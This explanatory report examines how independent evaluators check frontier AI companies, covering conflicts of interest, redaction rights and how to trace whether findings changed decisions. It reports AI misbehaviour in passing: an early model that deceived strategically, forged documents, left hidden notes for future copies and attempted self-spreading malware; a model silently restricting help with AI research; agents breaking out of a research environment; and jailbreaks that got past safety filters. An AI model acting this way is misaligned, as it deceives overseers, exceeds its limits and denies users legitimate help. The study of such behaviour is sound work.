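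The supplier audits partly support this argument. On average, better-trained auditors recorded about one more violation, while returning auditors recorded 0.3 fewer and auditors paid by the factory recorded 0.6 fewer. In that setting, a skilled auditor with a mild conflict of interest would have recorded more violations than an unskilled auditor with no conflict. But those auditors learned their skills on courses, not by working for the factories they inspected.

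Evaluators can often get the expertise without the worst conflicts of interest. A former OpenAI engineer who has sold any shares can help assess Google. If only a former employee understands the system, that person can advise on where to look while colleagues write the conclusions. Two American heart associations have a similar rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a member with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

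### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals reduce different kinds of dependence, and none of them removes every kind.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods | The influence of past and future jobs | Fees, donors and the next invitation |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one company's fees | The company's choice of evaluator |
| Assignment by a third body | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | The company's control over access |
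| State evaluators | Dependence on fees and donors | Political pressure, and invitations where access is voluntary |
| Licensing or scoring | Conflicts that the criteria cover | The company's choice among approved evaluators |

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. Making former employees wait before they evaluate their old company keeps scarce experts out of the work. Making evaluators wait before they join a company they have assessed avoids this and directly addresses the conflict of interest created by a pending job offer. It may make evaluators harder to recruit, though, because AI companies can pay far more than nonprofits.

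With pooled funding, several companies pay into a fund and an independent body pays the evaluators, so no company can punish a harsh report by withholding its fee. But if each company still picks its evaluator, a reputation for leniency still helps evaluators win work. Duflo and colleagues thought random assignment was needed to solve this problem.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, which is much closer to the Gujarat reform. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from the companies that joined and assign the auditors itself. The idea is good, but joining would be voluntary, and the companies with the weakest safety practices would have the least reason to join unless customers, insurers or regulators rewarded them for it. The proposal also acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions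 have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A clearinghouse under political pressure could assign a lenient auditor to a favoured company and a hostile one to its rival.

A state evaluator funded by taxpayers can keep operating through a long dispute with a company. But where testing is voluntary, it still depends on the company for access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company. Compulsory access would remove that reason, but the evaluator would still face political pressure.

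Licensing is moving fastest. Kalkar and colleagues describe a September 2026 California law that lets organisations earn a state designation as independent verifiers, though no company has to use one. In a Connecticut pilot, the state selects up to five verifiers. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to be assessed by a licensed organisation every six months.

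According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the European Union's AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from a company's managerial, financial or operational influence. A public score could make an evaluator that defers to the company less useful as cover, because customers would see that it had scored badly. But Gujarat also certified its auditors, so licensing is likely to work much better if someone re-checks a sample of the work. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could do this.

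A company that wants credible scrutiny can act without waiting for any of these institutions. It could let an outside body choose its next evaluator, or sign a fixed-fee contract for several years that it can end early only for stated causes and with a published explanation. A company seeking cover would have good reason to refuse such terms. If the contract lets the company leave at any time, a reader can ask which evaluators it has stopped inviting and what their last reports concluded.

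## Checking what the partner may say in public

An evaluator with good access, enough time and no financial stake can find a serious fault and still be unable to tell anyone outside the company. Depending on the contract, the public may get the evaluator's own report, a version the company has cut, one sentence written by the company, or nothing. A company that controls publication can release the favourable results and withhold the rest, so these terms affect what readers can learn from good news as well as bad.

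*Editorial control* is the evaluator's right to decide what its report concludes. A *redaction right* is the company's right to have specified information removed before publication. The two can coexist, so an evaluator may be free to reach any conclusion while the company removes the evidence for it.

### From silence to full editorial control

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure: no information about an assessment, a statement that it took place, a summary report and a detailed report. These levels describe how much the public gets to read, but who controls the wording also matters. The table combines the two and ranks the partner's rights from weakest to strongest.

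| What the evaluator may publish | What a favourable result tells a reader | What silence tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, under a confidentiality agreement | Almost nothing, since only the company can mention it | Nothing, unless the reader knows the test took place |
| Nothing, but the company adds a line to its system card | The company had something it was willing to mention | The evaluator may have disagreed or found little |
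| A summary the company approves | The evaluator accepts these words, but perhaps not what they leave out | The company may have refused approval |
| A report with redactions | The conclusion is the evaluator's, but readers may be unable to check it | A missing topic may be a redaction, unless the report rules this out |
| A report under full editorial control | This is the evaluator's view, within the limits of its access | The evaluator had nothing to report or chose to leave it out |

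METR did its early work under the weakest of these terms. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that this confidential work was not meaningful oversight. Her remark is credible because METR had an interest in claiming the opposite. A company may still act on a private warning, but outsiders can't see whether it did, so the company can't fairly cite the work as evidence of good conduct.

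A line in a system card such as "Outside experts tested the model before release" is only slightly better, because it is true whatever the experts concluded. A reader can ask the named evaluator whether it may publish its own account of the testing and whether it may describe its contract. If it may do neither, its name in the card is little evidence that the partnership is genuine.

A favourable report can be useful evidence even if the company had the right to block an unfavourable one. Suppose again that an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a serious gap in a company's monitoring if one exists, and that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that one does. A clean report from an honest evaluator lowers the reader's estimate to 8%. The report is weaker evidence if the company quietly hired three such evaluators and published one clean report. If their mistakes are independent, the chance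 that at least one of the three misses a real gap is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and the published report lowers the estimate only to 17%.

A missing report can also be evidence. Suppose the company blocks every bad report, and half of the clean ones never appear for ordinary reasons such as a lack of staff time. A reader who knows that an evaluation took place but sees no report should raise the estimate from 30% to about 44%. Readers can make this adjustment only if they know about the evaluation, so a company that announces every evaluation before it starts gives up much of the benefit of a veto.

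### Secrets and unwelcome findings

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the company a narrow right to redact. The company may remove sensitive information, but the evaluator keeps editorial control, so nobody can remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Suppose an evaluator writes that a setting called "batch mode" turns off the monitoring of a company's AI agents, and that nobody noticed for four months. The setting's name could help an attacker, so the company has a good reason to remove it, at least until it has repaired the fault. Revealing how long the fault went unnoticed would only embarrass the company. A fair redaction would therefore still say that a simple change of settings had turned off the monitoring for four months. If the company removed the whole passage, it would be using the need to protect the setting's name as an excuse to hide the finding.

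A reader can't see the removed text but can ask the evaluator who might misuse it and whether the finding is still supported without it. The reader can also ask whether the redaction expires, since a security flaw usually stops being sensitive once the company has fixed it.

Sometimes the evidence for a finding is itself a trade secret. For example, the best evidence of how fast a company's research is moving is data that its competitors would want. Even an honest redaction may then remove most of the support for a conclusion, so it is very important that the evaluator has the right to say when this has happened. Without that right, readers can't tell a complete report from one whose most damaging material has been removed.

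METR now puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its statement says that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Once readers expect such a statement, a company can no longer insist on an important redaction without them noticing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

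### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues in one section that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. Misalignment means aims or behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend. The report sets out this argument as eight claims. Some are about what the models can do, for instance that they are unlikely to be very good at acting without being detected. Others are about how likely the models are to be misaligned, or whether safeguards would stop misaligned models from causing such harm.

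Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's response on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

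The disagreement over why the risk is low matters more than the shared conclusion suggests. Good safeguards may also keep the risk low for the next model, but the models' weakness stops being a reason for reassurance as they improve, and Anthropic improves them quickly.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made small changes, mostly to wording, and kept all its conclusions. METR had agreed to the veto and redaction terms before Anthropic gave up its veto over reports by METR's embedded team.

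METR worked from the internal version of the risk report, so some of its evidence still isn't public. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Telling readers this is much more useful than only telling them that something is missing, because those who had read only the public version learn that they should have less confidence in the monitoring.

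METR described the review as relatively lightweight and did not inspect any of Anthropic's systems for it. The review is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic had not proved its case than that the monitoring would fail in use. Anthropic's decision to allow the criticism to be published counts in its favour. But a company can allow criticism without addressing it, and addressing this criticism would require better evidence about the safeguards.

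### The November assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had much more access this time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. METR held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

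METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is an index Anthropic developed that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

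In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore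 learn that METR saw nothing likely to prevent further acceleration, but they don't learn why, even though this may be the most important question in the assessment.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is specific and believable, since METR had seen data about training methods and computing power. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic did not immediately comment on the findings.

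In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic did say that it "may imminently meet" a related threshold, which its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The policy defines this roughly as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra compared METR's public report with that definition and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

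METR's published doubts about the threshold are better evidence of its freedom than the alarming headline, because an admission about the threshold would be awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic could have let the headline through and still hidden bad news, since investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast, especially just before a listing.

### Vouching for evidence or publishing it

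The November redactions made readers rely heavily on METR's word. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, calls this kind of arrangement "evidence-laundering" in notes on the forum LessWrong, though he doesn't mean it as an insult. An evaluator launders evidence when its conclusion rests on facts its report doesn't state.

If a report says that an evaluator sent 100 harmful requests past a monitor and the monitor caught 62, readers have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they can decide for themselves whether 62 is good enough. If the report says only that the evaluator saw private data and considers the monitor adequate, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment too. That matters more when the data is hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure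 what to make of it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should first produce facts. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share details in private, so they learn from one another mostly through publication. Publication also lets scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, join the argument. It exposes lenient evaluators too, because outsiders can see how little evidence supports their verdicts. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal. It explained METR's methods but left out its prompts and code, and Cotra tells careful readers that their interpretation is "about as good as mine".

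The case for vouching is that some evidence would otherwise stay inside the company. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR avoided attributing some information to particular companies and deliberately made the four companies hard to compare. Shlegeris observes that companies have more to lose by sharing information when they are easy to compare. The report is therefore useful for learning the general level of risk but nearly useless to an investor choosing between the four.

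Raters who use only public evidence face a dilemma when a company reveals nothing. If they make their best guess, a company with surprisingly bad practices does better by hiding them. If they assume the worst, the company can tell its staff and customers that the raters are uninformed. Shlegeris cites AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies. It gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

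Vouching is useful when the evidence is truly sensitive, but readers should treat it as expert testimony, not as data. They can first work out what the public part supports by itself. In the November assessment, the public part supports a speed-up somewhere between slight and nearly threefold. They can then ask whether a second evaluator has seen the private part and agrees. Officials may also be able to demand the private part. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

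### What staff can tell an evaluator

Evaluators can publish only what they learn, and they learn some of it from employees who speak frankly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't specify what they had done.

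The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

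The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Without the text of the policy and a description of the breach, an outsider can't tell which happened. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed people for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

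Whoever is right, employees who learn that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, and don't know what he did wrong, have good reason to be less candid with the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish honest mistakes.

The terms for OpenAI's embedded assessors are not reassuring on this point. NPR reported that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four outside organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

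An approved list gives the people on it some protection, because OpenAI could hardly call an authorised conversation a breach. But the engineer with the most worrying story may not be on the list, and may keep quiet because Apollo's team would have to involve OpenAI before discussing it.

### When published disagreement is cover

A company can benefit from mild public criticism. An evaluator that never disagrees looks beholden to the company, so a few complaints the company can tolerate make the evaluator's agreement more convincing. The company can then quote the agreement and leave out the complaints. For example, "METR agreed that the risk was low" is an accurate statement about the October review, but it is misleading because it omits METR's criticisms.

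In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges even thinks that presenting METR as one looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The essay came out in September, before both of METR's autumn reports, which make it harder to dismiss METR as deferential. But the reports don't answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic can carry on as before even if METR publishes that a risk report is far from adequate.

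METR's longer record suggests that its criticism is substantive. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low. In March 2026, METR (2026) disputed the alignment assessment in the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. During this period, Anthropic revised its text in response to outside comments or new information. METR published separate reviews of the earlier and later versions, with an account of the differences, so readers can see what METR thought before the company changed anything.

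Whether a criticism is mild can be judged by what the company would have to do if it were correct. If an evaluator complains that a report is badly organised, the company only has to edit it. If METR was right in October, Anthropic needs much better evidence about its monitoring before its models become capable of serious harm. If METR's suspicion about the early warning threshold was right, Anthropic's models had passed one of the company's own warning points by July without the company acknowledging it. Neither criticism is mild, so Anthropic's response to them is a fair test of the partnership. If a later risk report covers much stronger models but offers no better evidence that the safeguards work, the October review will have done more for Anthropic's reputation than for its safety.

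## Tracing a finding to a changed decision

To judge whether a finding such as METR's October criticism of Anthropic influenced a company, a reader has to estimate both how much the company changed and how likely the partner is to have caused the change. Both estimates are needed because the size of a change alone doesn't show whether the partner caused it.

### A scale of effects

The possible responses to a finding, in order of how much they disturb the company's plans, are:

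1. No response. The company goes ahead as planned and repairs nothing.
2. Changed wording. It corrects a system card or softens a claim.
3. A fix. It repairs the particular fault the partner reported.
4. A new safeguard. It adds or rebuilds a defence against a whole class of faults.
5. A condition on release. It limits who may use the model, or makes wider release depend on a further test.
6. A delay. It postpones the model, or suspends one that customers already use.
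7. Cancellation. It abandons the model.

Responses further down this list are stronger evidence of influence because the company gives up more. But they don't necessarily benefit the public more. Spending one day repairing a flaw that lets criminals take over users' accounts may prevent more harm than postponing a launch by two weeks and changing nothing in the meantime.

### Four tests for a cause

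Political scientists use *process tracing* to find out what caused an event in a single case. They reconstruct the steps that led to the event and look for evidence that distinguishes between rival explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens a hypothesis and how much failing weakens it.

Suppose an evaluator reports on 4 May that simple rewording gets past a model's filter for weapons questions, and the company releases the model on 1 June with a better filter. The hypothesis is that the report caused the improvement.

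A *straw in the wind* is evidence that shifts the odds only slightly. For example, if the company thanks the evaluator in its system card, it is a little more likely that the evaluator's finding influenced the decision. But companies thank partners for many reasons, and a lack of thanks would hardly count against the hypothesis.

A hypothesis must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing doesn't prove it. In this example, the report can have led to the new filter only if work on the filter started after the report. If the engineers finished the filter by 28 April, the report can't have caused it. If they started on 6 May, the report may have been the reason, but so may a complaint from the company's own testers on 5 May.

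A *smoking gun* is evidence that strongly confirms the hypothesis if found, but whose absence does little to disprove it. One example would be a work order from 6 May that quotes the evaluator's reworded question as the reason for the new filter. If no such order exists, the engineers may have agreed on the repair in conversation.

A *doubly decisive* test either confirms a hypothesis and rules out the others, or refutes it. Suppose the company has to log the true reason for every change to its filters, and an outside body checks the log. An entry that lists the evaluator's report as the only reason would confirm the hypothesis that the report caused the change, and an entry that lists a different reason would refute it. According to BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, evidence this strong is rarely available.

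In Bayesian terms, failing a hoop test has a likelihood ratio near zero, and finding a smoking gun has a very high one. Collier cautions against applying the four labels rigidly, because how strong evidence is depends on what the reader already knows. The work order would be a weaker smoking gun if the company routinely attached evaluators' examples to repairs it had already planned.

The usual rival explanations are that the company's own testers found the fault, that the company had already planned to fix it, or that someone else applied pressure. In June 2026, Anthropic gave way to public criticism within days of launching Claude Fable 5. The model had been limiting its help with some requests about developing advanced AI, with no notice to the user. Anthropic apologised and said it would make these limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’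 AI Researchers Using Claude*). If an evaluator had privately complained about the same policy that week, it would have been easy to give the evaluator too much credit for the change.

Rival explanations don't always exclude one another. For example, a company's testers and an outside evaluator may both find a fault, and the outside report may then settle an internal argument about whether to fix it. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with a fuller account of how rival explanations can be related.

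### The documents that supply the tests

Outsiders seldom see work orders, so they rely on what the company and the evaluator publish. Dated findings let anyone run a hoop test by checking whether the change came after the report. If a system card describes a finding and a repair but dates neither, readers have to trust the company about which came first.

A developer's written response that addresses the evaluator's recommendations one by one can be close to conclusive evidence that a finding changed a decision. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan for doing so, and report periodically on its progress. They also want evaluators to list the recommendations the developer has not yet addressed, so that nobody has to rely on the developer to disclose its own omissions.

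OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, recording which of the outside reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is good evidence that the reviewers caused the changes, since a company that only wanted to flatter its reviewers would have little reason to list the advice it turned down. But the changes were to the experiments OpenAI used to estimate the model's risks, so they don't show that the reviewers affected the decision to release it. In its 2025 account of outside testing, OpenAI promised to explain how such work had shaped deployment decisions, but the only specific change it described was the revision of the gpt-oss experiments.

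A retest by the partner shows whether a change worked, though not who caused it. The Decoder reported that, with GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept the UK institute from verifying whether OpenAI's repairs had worked.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it disclosed in the system card that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against deploying it, either internally or externally. Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported the advice.

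Apollo had put the early version in artificial situations where deception would help it reach a goal. The model deceived strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo thought these attempts probably wouldn't have worked and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo based its advice on how often the model schemed.

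Anthropic replied that its own staff had already seen largely the same behaviour. It attributed most of the problem to the early version being too ready to obey harmful *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none of the tests used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

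While investigating the obedience problem, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only set of fine-tuning data that contained harmful system prompts. It didn't think this was the only cause, and it had to change the training in several ways to correct the behaviour. In one test, which asked the model to help sell sham medical products, early versions complied almost every time, while the final model's compliance fell back to the much lower rate of previous Claude models.

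The released model therefore differed from the one Apollo had warned about, so Apollo may have influenced Anthropic. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have released such an early version anyway. The system card also doesn't date Apollo's report, Anthropic's own first observations or the discovery of the missing data, so readers can't tell which came first.

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic already knew about the problem, as the company says. This is plausible because the system card describes many tests by Anthropic's staff that found similar behaviour. The claim is also convenient for Anthropic, because a company looks more competent if its own testers found the problem. METR's March 2026 test of Anthropic's monitoring is easier to credit because it found vulnerabilities that were new to the company.

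Apollo's advice against *internal* deployment may have been the more demanding part, since companies use unfinished models in their own work. Anthropic says it reviewed internal and external pilot use of Opus 4, but doesn't say whether staff had used the early version or whether anyone restricted it after Apollo's report. A dated restriction would have been much stronger evidence of Apollo's influence than the later release of a better model.

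Apollo's tests weren't rerun on the final model either. Instead, Anthropic inferred from similar scenarios in its own automated audits that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. That may well be true, but Apollo could have checked it by rerunning its tests.

Anthropic made a real repair, but the evidence that Apollo caused it is weak. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing advice that embarrassed it.

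### Repairs after government tests

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the British and American institutes. Both companies had reason to praise the institutes, since governments can regulate them and may buy their products. But the accounts describe specific faults and fixes, which makes them much more useful than general praise. The American institute also describes the collaboration on its own page, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

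The clearest case is in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI, the American institute, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and attacked the system after its release. It found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

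At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections would block an attack. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

The speed of the repair is nearly conclusive evidence that CAISI's report prompted it. OpenAI is unlikely to have been about to find and repair the same flaws on its own, since even the people who discovered them first thought they were harmless. But CAISI reported the flaws after the launch, so the finding led only to a fix and couldn't have changed the decision to release the product.

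The UK institute's work came early enough to affect a release. From May 2025, it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, before and during the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI fixed its products, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. The institute then attacked the improved system, and the two teams repeated the process.

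The repeated retests make this case unusually strong. By OpenAI's account, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, anyone developing an attack that worked across many requests would have set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the account. Part of the credit belongs to OpenAI's other testers, who spent more than 5,000 hours on the same kind of safeguards, but the institute can take credit for the repair of specific faults it reported, such as settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters.

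Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a larger effect, which counts as a new safeguard on the scale of effects. Government testers found an attack that disguised harmful conversations so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic wrote that this prompted it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks instead of blocking the single example.

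Here Anthropic itself attributes the redesign to the finding, and the redesign closely fits the fault. But Anthropic says testers found faults both before and after deployment and doesn't say when they found this one, so readers can't tell whether it released a model with the old design. It also doesn't say whether the institutes tried the same class of attacks on the rebuilt safeguards, though it kept giving them access to its latest systems.

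In October 2026, after METR and Redwood Research had tested its internal monitoring, OpenAI reported that it now monitored every run in which its most capable models learn by trial and error. The tests may have led to this change, since they came first. But OpenAI was also strengthening its security after its agents had broken out of a research environment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, and that incident alone might have led to the change.

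### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

As with the testing windows, most of these examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic partly because they disclose more. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may have acted on outside findings without disclosing it. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that more companies signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, so similar accounts may follow.

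More is known about what happens when someone reports a fault uninvited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have one. Google argues that these programmes are unsuitable because jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

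In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for making a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. As far as outsiders can tell, the report changed nothing, although xAI could have fixed the fault without writing back. Barton-Cooper was an independent researcher, not xAI's partner, so the episode is better evidence about how xAI handles bad news than about its partnerships.

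An established partner may get more attention but not necessarily more influence. FAR.AI, a nonprofit run by Gleave, tests models for several leading developers before release. In its experience, companies listen, but they dispute how serious a fault is, decide alone when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would grade reports and publish how long fixes take. Those figures would be very useful for process tracing because the dates would come from someone other than the company.

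### Two models the US government held up

In the summer of 2026, two leading models were suspended or restricted in connection with outside testing, both times under pressure from the US government.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

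Anthropic objected immediately in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), calling the finding narrow and arguing that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all releases of leading models. It pointed out that the US government, the UK institute and private groups had helped its staff test the safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. None of them had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic's later tests indicated that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

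Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reported that CAISI had reviewed the safeguards first. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.

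The link between Amazon's report and the new filter is strong, because Anthropic built the filter to block what the report described. The link between the report and the suspension is also strong but less direct, because Anthropic suspended the model in response to a government order it thought was mistaken. Without the order, Anthropic might still have improved the filter, but it almost certainly wouldn't have withdrawn the model. Politics may also have played a part, since The Information described the dispute as a "tense showdown". According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the suspension is weak evidence that the fault was serious.

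The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said it did so because the model's abilities resembled those of Mythos, and because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI began on 26 June with a small group of customers whom the government first had to clear. OpenAI confirmed in the system card that it had limited the preview at the government's request, but wrote only that it had "shared" the customers' participation with the government.

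CAISI then did more testing while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration. It is unclear from the remark whether those changes were to the model, its safeguards or its release plans.

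OpenAI's own document is clear evidence that the government influenced the limited release, but not that a test finding did. The government held the model up, reportedly because of the model's ability and because the government wanted to test it. Nobody has publicly named a fault that CAISI found and OpenAI had to repair before the wider launch.

### Delays the companies chose themselves

Companies have also held models back on their own initiative. Such a decision can be evidence that a company takes safety seriously, but a partner deserves credit for it only if something connects the partner to the decision.

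Anthropic said it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 based on its own judgment of the model's hacking abilities. Outside testers may have agreed, but the public explanation isn't based on a partner's finding. Sceptics attribute the restriction to a shortage of computing power, an explanation that doesn't involve a partner either.

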